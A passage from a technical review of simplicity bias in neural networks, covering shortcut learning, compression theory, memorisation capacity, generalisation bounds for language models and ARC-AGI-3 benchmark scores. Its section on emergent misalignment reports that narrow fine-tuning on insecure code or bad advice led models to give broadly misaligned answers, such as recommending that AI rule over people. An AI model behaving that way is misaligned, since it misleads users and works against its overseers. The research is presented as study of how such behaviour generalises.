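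*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when a linear model will prefer such a shortcut. Let the bird contribute an input of size β_c that always has the sign of the label, and the background an input of size β_s that has the right sign in a share α of the examples. The average products with the label are β_c and β_s(2α − 1), so the background gets the larger weight at first if

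β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

With α = 0.95, the background outweighs the bird if its input is more than 1.11 times as large. A large, conspicuous feature can therefore outweigh a more reliable one.

Suppose the background input has magnitude 2 and the bird input has magnitude 1. After the first step, the background's weight is 1.8 times the bird's. A waterbird on water gets an output proportional to 1.8 × 2 + 1 = 4.6, but a waterbird on land gets −1.8 × 2 + 1 = −2.6, so it is misclassified. With only two inputs, further training eventually corrects this, because the misclassified birds continue to affect the weight updates and the model can fit them only by relying on the bird input. An overparameterised network can also fit them by memorising them.

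### What the preference costs in robustness

A classifier that uses a single feature is easy to fool. In the slab data, the linear coordinate of some examples is only 0.1 away from the cut, so a change of that size can reverse the network's answer. A classifier that takes a vote among all 50 coordinates is harder to fool, because an attacker has to push about 25 of them across a cut. If each needs a change of at least 0.1, the total change has a length of at least √25 × 0.1 = 0.5, five times as much. Networks of this size can represent the voting classifier, but training with SGD does not produce it.

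Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that, when added to every input, makes a network fail on most of them. In the slab data, 99.6% of that change was in the linear coordinate. For DenseNet121 on the joined images, 99.3% was in the pixels of the digit. Changes that made one architecture fail also tended to make others fail, as expected if they all rely on the same simplest feature.

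The networks' outputs hardly changed when Shah and colleagues scrambled every complex feature, so a network can be just as confident when 49 features contradict its answer as when they all support it. A monitor that uses confidence to detect unusual data would miss the conflict. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same mechanism explains many failures on real data, but their evidence comes from data sets they designed to show it.

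### Learning the activation function

*Neural Redshift* found that the bias of an untrained network depends heavily on its activation function. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used this to ask which bias suits which task. They let the data choose the activation function:

1. Describe the activation function by its height at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines, so that it can take almost any shape.
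2. Train a network with this function from new random weights on part of the training data.
3. Adjust the heights to lower the network's error on the rest of the training data, and repeat from step 2.
4. Fix the resulting function and train a new network with it in the usual way.

One measure of a trained network's complexity adds up all the rises and falls in its output along a straight line from one training input to another. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again scores 3.

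ReLU was close to the best choice for classifying images, and learned activation functions gave little or no improvement over it on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The search arrived at a smooth variant that closely resembles the widely used GELU when it started from ReLU, and at a wave-like function that worked about as well when it started from zero. This fits the suggestion in *Neural Redshift* that researchers kept the architectures that suited their data.

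The result changed when the network performed the same classification task with a single output, the class number, instead of a separate output for each class. A prediction counted as correct if it rounded to the right number.

| Data set | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with the function learned for that data set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% |
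| CIFAR10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

The class numbers are arbitrary, so similar images can need very different outputs, which a smooth function cannot provide. The networks with learned activations computed more complex functions, and more complex networks were more accurate on this task. In ordinary classification, complexity and accuracy were not clearly related. Both tasks use the same images, so no one could have determined which bias would work by measuring the images alone.

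Teney and colleagues also tested 16 tables of real data. ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees, as other researchers had found. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and learning a separate function for each column gave the best results. Such a function can make the output jump at a particular value of one column, as a decision tree does. The best level of complexity varied from table to table, and on some tables simple functions were best and ReLU did quite well.

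Another check suggests that the architecture causes the difference. When Teney and colleagues randomly changed the parameters of trained networks, the most accurate architecture produced much more complex functions than the others. Complex functions must therefore occupy more of the parameter space around its solutions than around those of the other architectures.

For algorithmic tasks such as modular addition, the learned activation functions looked like sine waves. On modular addition with p = 27, they made networks generalise about ten times faster than ReLU and practically eliminated grokking. A single activation function learned on 22 such tasks gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. However, some of these networks later lost accuracy on new examples, while ReLU networks that grokked kept it.

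The sine-like activation functions change which solutions are simple for a network, as well as weakening its simplicity bias. For example, a network can do modular addition with a few sines and cosines. That solution is short if the network's units compute waves, but long if the network has to build each wave from straight pieces. Teney and colleagues caution that complexity is only one aspect of an inductive bias, since networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy on SVHN.

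All these experiments used small MLPs, and each activation function was fitted to its task, which gives it an advantage over a general-purpose function such as ReLU. The experiments still show that typical networks can be too biased towards simplicity for ordinary tasks without distribution shift.

### Paying for a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a learner will use a simple feature and when a complex one. They assume that the learner picks the rule that gives the shortest message of the kind Goldblum and colleagues used to compress labels, which contains a description of the rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. If the rule takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of ℓ bits of uncertainty per label, the expected length for N examples is

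L + Nℓ.

The description of a rule has a fixed length, while the description of its errors gets longer as the data grows. Minimising the total length therefore favours a short rule when there are few examples, even if that rule is often wrong, and justifies a longer one when there are many.

The test images show coloured digits, and the task is to tell whether each digit is at least 5. The images come from two groups. In one, green means a small digit and red a large one, and in the other the colours are reversed. Each image has a watermark, a pattern of dots at its edge, that identifies its group, but only a learner that has memorised all the patterns can use it.

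Suppose that 75% of the images come from the first group and that 15% of the labels don't match the digit. The colours follow the labels, including the wrong ones. Colour alone is then right 75% of the time, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty per label. The shape of the digit is right 85% of the time and leaves 0.610 bits. The watermark and colour together always give the label. Let the three rules take 20, 2,000 and 20,000 bits to describe, which are figures assumed for illustration. The total message lengths in bits are:

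| Training examples | No rule, list the labels | Colour | Digit shape | Watermark and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **50** | 61 | 2,030 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **831** | 2,610 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 16,246 | **14,197** | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 40,584 | 32,492 | **20,000** |

With 50 examples, memorising the labels is cheapest. Colour becomes worth its description at about 106 examples. After that, the learner changes rules twice more. A simpler rule and a more complex one cost the same when L₁ + Nℓ₁ = L₂ + Nℓ₂, which gives

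N = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

The learner switches from colour to digit shape after (2,000 − 20)/(0.811 − 0.610), or about 9,800 examples, so enough data removes the colour shortcut. It switches from digit shape to the watermark after (20,000 − 2,000)/0.610, or about 29,500 examples. More data than that does harm, because the learner then relies on patterns that will be missing or different in images from a new source. Between the two thresholds, the simplicity bias keeps the learner from overfitting to the watermark, and limiting the data acts as a form of regularisation.

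The formula also implies that the learner will abandon the shortcut sooner if the data are more varied. If the groups were more evenly mixed, so that colour was right only 60% of the time, the learner would abandon colour after about 5,500 examples instead of 9,800. If the shortcut is never wrong in the training data, as with the images that join digits to photographs, ℓ₁ cannot exceed ℓ₂, and no amount of data of the same kind will make the learner give it up.

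To test the theory, Marty and colleagues first measured how many bits a real network needs for each rule. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra bits due to the network's errors while it was still learning. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. They then trained small MLPs on data with competing features, at many training set sizes, and recorded when the networks changed from one feature to another. The predicted and observed change points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks changed to digit shape with less training data when colour was less reliable, and they needed more data to change away from the watermark when it had more patterns. Real networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

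The theory does not independently explain why colour is simpler than shape, because this measure of simplicity comes from the network's own learning. Its prediction could still have been wrong, because the simplicity measurements come from one set of experiments and the change points from another.

The slab experiment with the noisy coordinate is a harder test. In it, 10% of the labels are random given the linear coordinate, and each of these takes one bit to encode, which adds up to 4,000 bits for 40,000 examples. A 7-slab rule avoids those bits and needs only five more cuts, which take about 50 bits at 10 bits each. A learner that counted bits in this ordinary way would choose the slabs, but the networks did not. The result fits Marty and colleagues' account only if learning the slabs takes these networks more than 4,000 bits, as measured from their own errors. That is possible, but neither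 paper measured it.

### Whether the bias or the data is at fault

One interpretation of these failures is that the simplicity bias is harmful under distribution shift. Another is that the shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well, so the failures should not be attributed to the learner.

The second reading fits the joined images well. Nothing in them indicates that the photograph matters more than the digit. If the networks had learned to recognise trucks and someone had then scrambled the photographs, they would have failed just as badly. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no bias can be right about every such choice. Shah and colleagues offer a partial answer: a network could use both halves and so withstand small changes to either. That would be sensible for a learner that cannot know which feature will remain reliable. But when the two halves indicate different labels,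 the training data give even this network no basis for preferring one over the other.

The results on the noisy slabs do not fit the second reading. The networks made avoidable errors on new data from the same source, even though about 2,000 training examples contradicted the linear coordinate. A perfect rule was available, and the networks could learn it when the linear coordinate was absent. The results on tables and regression tasks also count against this reading, since changing the activation function improved accuracy without any change in the data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that the bias can harm some groups of people or objects if one group is more complex for the network than another, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

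It is therefore useful to separate tasks by whether the shortcut makes errors in the training data. If it makes none, the data can't show which feature is intended, and someone has to supply that information. When the shortcut does make errors, a learner with a different bias, or with more examples, could use them to identify the intended feature. The bird photographs barely belong to this second group, because the few exceptions are easy to memorise.

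### Attempts to reduce the bias

Shah and colleagues tried most of the standard remedies on their own data. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the scale of the starting weights made no difference, and neither did dropout or weight decay. With adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors, networks became more robust by combining several simple features, but they still did not use the complex ones.

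Averaging the answers of several networks helped only when the features were equally simple. Different random starts then led to different features, and combining ten networks raised accuracy from 75% to about 95%. When a simple but noisy feature was present, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so averaging did not help. The only partial success came from starting with networks that already used the slabs. After further training with the linear coordinate present, some of them still used the slabs, though less than before.

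The activation functions of Teney and colleagues can steer a network towards either the digit or the photograph in a joined image. A ReLU network relied on the digits, and when only the photograph was informative, it did no better than the 10% expected from guessing. An activation function learned to favour the photographs raised this accuracy, but not to the level of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. Learning this function also required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the method depends on someone knowing in advance which feature is the right one.

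In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) finds that most other proposals have similar requirements. Some use information about the data the network will eventually have to work on. Others give more weight to misclassified examples, which teaches the network nothing more about the examples it already gets right. Another penalises imbalance between features, but needs data in which no simple feature is perfectly predictive. Yunis knows of no general solution.

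Yunis's own method needs no information about the task. After training a network, he breaks each weight matrix down into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix responds to them. He assumes that the strongest directions carry the features the network has learned. He then stores the top three input directions of each matrix, restarts training from new random weights, and removes from every training step the part that lies along a stored direction. If the stored direction is (1, 0) and the step would be (3, 1), the network takes the step (0, 1) instead. Each further round blocks more directions.

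On the joined images, a small MLP relied entirely on the digits in the first rounds. In later rounds, replacing the photograph with one from the other class caused errors on more than 60% of the images, so the network had begun to use the photographs. Training with Muon, a recent optimiser that makes more use of a matrix's weaker directions, did not have this effect. But error on ordinary images rose with each round, because the method works by destroying the information from the digits. It produces a series of networks with different weaknesses, none of which uses both features well.

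The method did not carry over to larger image networks, where groups of networks trained this way were no better than groups trained from different random starts. A related method, which penalises the networks in a group for treating the same pairs of images as similar, made the group's combined internal features considerably more useful for a new task. For language models, the thesis claims that the benefits of such methods extend beyond classification, but it found no significant improvement when it compared several variants with ordinary groups of models.

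## What large language models add

A large language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats per token. A typical trained model has a loss of about 2.

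The original puzzle concerned networks that fit all their training data. Language models do not do this. Developers usually show them most of their text once or a few times, and the recipe that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation uses about 20 tokens for each parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, split the loss on new text into three parts:

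- the irreducible error, which remains even for someone who knows the true process, because people's next words are partly unpredictable;
- the approximation gap, by which the training loss exceeds the irreducible error;
- the generalisation gap.

For language models that make few passes over their text, the generalisation gap is extremely small compared with the other two parts. This is less surprising than it was for image classifiers, because in a single pass every batch is new to the model. The loss just before each update therefore measures error on unseen text.

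But a small gap only means the model does about as well on new text from the same sources as on its training text. It does not explain why a model can also handle tasks that barely appear in its training text, which is a question about distribution shift.

### How much a model can store

A language model might fail to interpolate because it is biased against memorising its training text or because it lacks the capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained transformers on uniformly random data, which has no pattern to learn, so any saving in the bits needed to encode the data must come from memorisation. The saving grew with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

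For example, a random string of 64 symbols, each chosen from 2,048, takes 704 bits to store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 500,000 parameters can store about 2,500 such strings. If it trains on 100,000 of them, it can store only about 2.5%.

By this figure, a model trained on 20 tokens of ordinary text per parameter can store roughly 3.6/20 = 0.18 bits, or 0.12 nats, per token. About 2 nats of uncertainty remain in each token, so memorisation could remove only about 6% of it. The small generalisation gap is therefore roughly what one would expect. The limit applies to the total stored across all the text, so a model can still store a passage that appears thousands of times.

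Other measurements give different numbers of bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data method on small transformers of six widths and found only 0.78. In both random-data studies, capacity grew almost linearly with the number of parameters, but the bits per parameter evidently depend on the model family, the data and the training. A lower figure would further reduce the estimate of memorised text.

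Morris and colleagues also trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on data sets of increasing size. The models memorised until their capacity was full. When the data exceeded that capacity, they began to generalise and memorised less about particular examples. Morris and colleagues call this grokking, although here the change comes from adding data rather than training longer.

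The networks in the random-label experiment had enough capacity to memorise their training data, so limited capacity cannot explain why they generalised on true labels. A language model trained on more text than it can store, however, can lower its loss beyond what memorising allows only by using patterns that many passages share. Limited capacity therefore explains part of what the two-part explanation attributes to a preference among perfect fits. It does not explain all of it, because many different sets of patterns could give the same loss on the training text but different answers elsewhere.

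### Bounds for language models

Compression bounds, which turn a short description of a trained network into a guarantee about its performance on new data, were hard to apply to language models for two reasons. The loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives the correct token approaches zero. Tokens in the same document also depend on one another, so they can't be counted as independent examples.

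*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) removed the first obstacle by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which caps the loss, and the second by treating whole documents as the examples. Its bounds were the first non-vacuous ones for pretrained language models and covered models with nearly a billion parameters. Larger models compressed better and had tighter bounds, the reverse of what the same group had found for image classifiers.

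Bounds that count each document as one example are hard to make non-vacuous, because modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi and colleagues note that these bounds needed compression by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades the model. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, therefore counted tokens, using martingales to allow each token to depend on the earlier ones. With so many more examples, milder compression was enough to obtain non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text.

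Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and b the number of bits kept for each parameter after rounding, the complexity per token is approximately

C = (N/D) · b · ln 2.

The older bound grows with √C and the main term of the new one with C, which is smaller when C is below 1. In their illustration, N/D is 1/20, b is 3 and the vocabulary V has 50,000 tokens, so C is about 1/9. The bound on the gap then has four terms:

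| Term | Size in nats per token |
|---|---|
| C · ln V, the complexity times the loss of random guessing | 1.22 |
| √(2C), the cost of mixing in uniform guesses | 0.47 |
| Extra loss due to rounding the parameters | 0.10 |
| Variation of the loss from token to token | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.8 |

With a training loss of 2 nats, this guarantees a loss of at most 3.8 nats on new tokens. A loss of 3.8 is equivalent to choosing between about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for a loss of 2 and 50,000 for random guessing. The guaranteed loss is much better than random guessing, but the gap it allows between training and new tokens, 1.8 nats, is about 15 times the 0.12 nats that memorisation could plausibly account for.

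Finzi and colleagues tested the theory on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and a public training set. As the models grew, the loss varied less and rounding raised it less, so the bound improved. But in the illustration these two terms add up to only 0.13 nats, so a large improvement has to come from the other terms, which shrink only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues did find that the information a model stores grows more slowly than its size.

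The bounds explain less about simplicity than the earlier ones for image networks. Apart from the rounding, C is just a comparison of the number of parameters with the number of tokens, as in classical statistics. It is small because there is a lot of text, and it would be equally small if the model's 3-bit parameters followed no pattern.

The guarantee is also narrow. It applies to a smoothed and rounded version of the model, and it bounds the average loss if the process that wrote the text drew each next token afresh after the same preceding words as in training. It doesn't cover new documents or new kinds of task. The bounds also take the training loss as given, so they don't explain why a model with so few parameters per token can get its loss down to 2 nats. That depends on the text and the training, and Finzi and colleagues say that the reasons for the regular decline of loss with scale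 are not yet well understood.

### What transformers find simple

Before training, GPT-2 had only a slight preference for sequences that repeat exactly, and it acquired most of that preference from text. Tests on functions of bits show a clearer bias in the architecture. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured how sensitive a function's output is to changing a single input bit. Transformers with random weights favoured low-sensitivity functions more than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After training, transformers also learned functions of lower sensitivity than LSTMs did.

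*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) suggests a mechanism. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, then mixes the values of the tokens in view according to how well their keys match the query. With random weights, all the matches are about equally good, so the layer roughly averages the values. If each of 100 tokens has a part shared by all of them and an independent part, averaging leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the independent part to about a tenth of its length. The shared part comes from the MLP layers between the attention layers, because their activation functions treat positive and negative inputs differently and so push all tokens in a common direction. If the representations of different inputs are nearly alike, changing one token should rarely change the output.

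A preference for low sensitivity can also make a transformer learn the wrong rule. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes experiments in which transformers failed to learn simple Boolean rules from noisy data, although their accuracy on noisy held-out data was nearly as high as possible. This can happen, for example, when the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit that the learner sees with a probability of 21%. On noisy inputs, the true rule is right about 87.5% of the time, because flipped bits often change its answer. Always answering 0 is also right 87.5% of the time. Because the two are almost equally accurate, a learner that prefers low sensitivity picks the constant answer, which is wrong whenever all three bits really are 1.

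Sensitivity is one measure of simplicity and program length is another, but Sterkenburg objected that a bias toward short programs means little until someone names the programming language. Research on transformers has named one, RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) surveys this literature and cites 2023 work that found transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits the training data. The tests used sequences longer than any in the training data, so they give evidence about a distribution shift, though on small algorithmic tasks rather than ordinary text. The survey also reports that transformers struggle to learn sensitive functions because these correspond to sharp solutions, which links sensitivity to flatness.

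The optimiser also contributes to the simplicity bias. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses attention without the usual nonlinear step. Each attention layer has several heads, which are copies of the mechanism that work in parallel. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, the weights grow one head at a time while those of the other heads stay near zero, so training explores solutions with one active head before solutions with two. A simplified version of the Muon optimiser removes this order. If the result carries over to full transformers, the choice of optimiser could change how strongly a model favours simple solutions, even when the architecture and training text are the same.

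### Learning from the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. The model then has an inductive bias in a second sense, because when several rules fit the few examples given, it continues according to one of them.

Pari, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Bias in Attention*, studied how this bias depends on the formula that turns matches into weights. Let sᵢ be the similarity between the query and key i, times a learned multiplier g, and let vᵢ be the value. They compared

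- linear attention: the average of sᵢvᵢ over the n keys;
- softmax attention, the standard form: the sum of e^(sᵢ)vᵢ, divided by the sum of e^(sᵢ).

Linear attention did better than softmax attention at regression, where the model has to predict the numerical label of a new input from labelled examples in the prompt. It did worse at looking up a stored item.

If the keys are inputs and the values are labels, linear attention gives exactly the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent from zero, with a step size of g/n. For lookup, suppose the query matches one key perfectly and has a similarity of 0.3 with each of 99 others. Linear attention gives the other items 29.7 times as much weight in total as the right one, whatever the multiplier. Softmax with a multiplier of 20 gives the right item more than 99.9% of the weight.

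Pari and colleagues then replaced the fixed formula with a polynomial that training could adjust. The polynomial can match linear attention exactly and softmax approximately. When they started it as linear attention, it came close to whichever of the two was better on each task. On regression, it did better with this start than when it started as an approximation of softmax. Both versions can express exactly the same functions, so the difference must come from training and its starting point.

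Whether it comes from simplicity is less certain. Linear attention is simpler, but it also works better for regression, so the linear start may have helped because it was already near a good answer. The lookup results are some evidence against this explanation, since the linear start was far from the better formula there and did little harm.

When this bias appears in a trained model's answers to prompts, it comes from both the model's architecture and its training data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two kinds of circuit that toy transformers use to adapt to their prompts, and the diversity of the training data affected which one prevailed.

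### Narrow training and broad changes

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a small data set, is a direct test of how large models generalise beyond their training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance recommending that AI rule over people. The original model almost never gave such answers.

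In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad change almost disappeared. The spread to other topics therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it, not on the code itself.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the work that followed. The effect differs from an ordinary jailbreak, because the model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In their cleanest versions, up to 40% of answers were misaligned. They could even produce it with a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to one weight matrix W. The layer's output becomes

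Wx + (a · x)b,

where only the vectors a and b are trainable. If x and b each have 5,000 coordinates, the adapter has 10,000 parameters, while W has 25 million. All it can do is push the layer's output along the single direction b.

Training data consisting of bad medical advice fit at least two rules: "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine". The data contain no questions outside medicine, so they do not distinguish the two, and which rule the fine-tuned model learns depends on its inductive bias. The model might favour the first rule because it lacks a condition and is therefore shorter, but this explanation assumes a language in which adding the condition makes the rule longer.

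Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). To get the narrow solution, they had to add a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original, which keeps the model's behaviour unchanged outside the chosen domain. The general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one for a change of the same size, and random disturbances of the parameters damaged it less. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text.

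The comparison measures simplicity rather than assuming it, but only in the sense of small weights and flat solutions, not description length. It also measures simplicity relative to one pretrained network. That network apparently already had a direction for bad advice in general, which helped it predict text that includes villains and bad advisers, so a small change was enough. A network with random weights has no such direction, and these experiments don't show which rule would be simpler for it. The preference could come mostly from the training text, as GPT-2's preference for repetition did.

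Two results from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) fit this reading. The researchers varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to see whether training would settle in a different solution. No strong run behaved better on broad questions while reaching as low a training loss. They could also use the model's internal activations before fine-tuning to predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards, so the pattern of generalisation was already partly present.

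*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. This was largely because the responses in the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equal, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. Soligo and colleagues measured stability against random changes in the parameters, not against further training, so these results do not contradict theirs. They do mean that further training can easily move a model out of the general solution as well as into it. The solution is also not fully general, since even in the cleanest versions most answers to broad questions were not misaligned.

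### Scores on unfamiliar tasks

The most obvious test of generalisation under distribution shift is to give a model tasks nobody has seen. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tries to do this with 135 small puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people without prior knowledge solved every game, while the best model at launch scored 0.37%.

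The score for a level is (human actions / model's actions)², capped at 1. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human reference player gets 1% on a level it solves. An overall score of 63% could mean that a model fails on more than a third of the material, or that it solves everything with 26% more actions than the human.

Scores rose very quickly, but they also varied with the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back:

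| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own interface, two settings changed | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official harness | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Harness with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings in the second row. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarises old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such general settings fair if they were not developed for the benchmark. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's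 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Within each pair, the model's parameters and any bias they contain are the same, but the scores differ by 30 points or more.

A harness can also contain knowledge that the model lacks. With a harness hand-built for a known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Undisclosed training data are a deeper problem, because nobody can infer an inductive bias from a model's answers without knowing which data the model had to fit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and has not explained the model's gain on that benchmark. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning, but training on many similar puzzles could also have contributed, even if none of the test games was among them.

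Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, suggest that it did. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there than on ARC-AGI-3. Before its first move in a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules, but it scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot identify the training data.

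High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that current systems can work out unfamiliar rules, so they do more than repeat stored text. But to attribute this ability to a simplicity bias, researchers would have to train different architectures on the same known data and test them with the same harness. *Sometimes less is more* compares transformers with MLPs under identical conditions, but on functions of bits.
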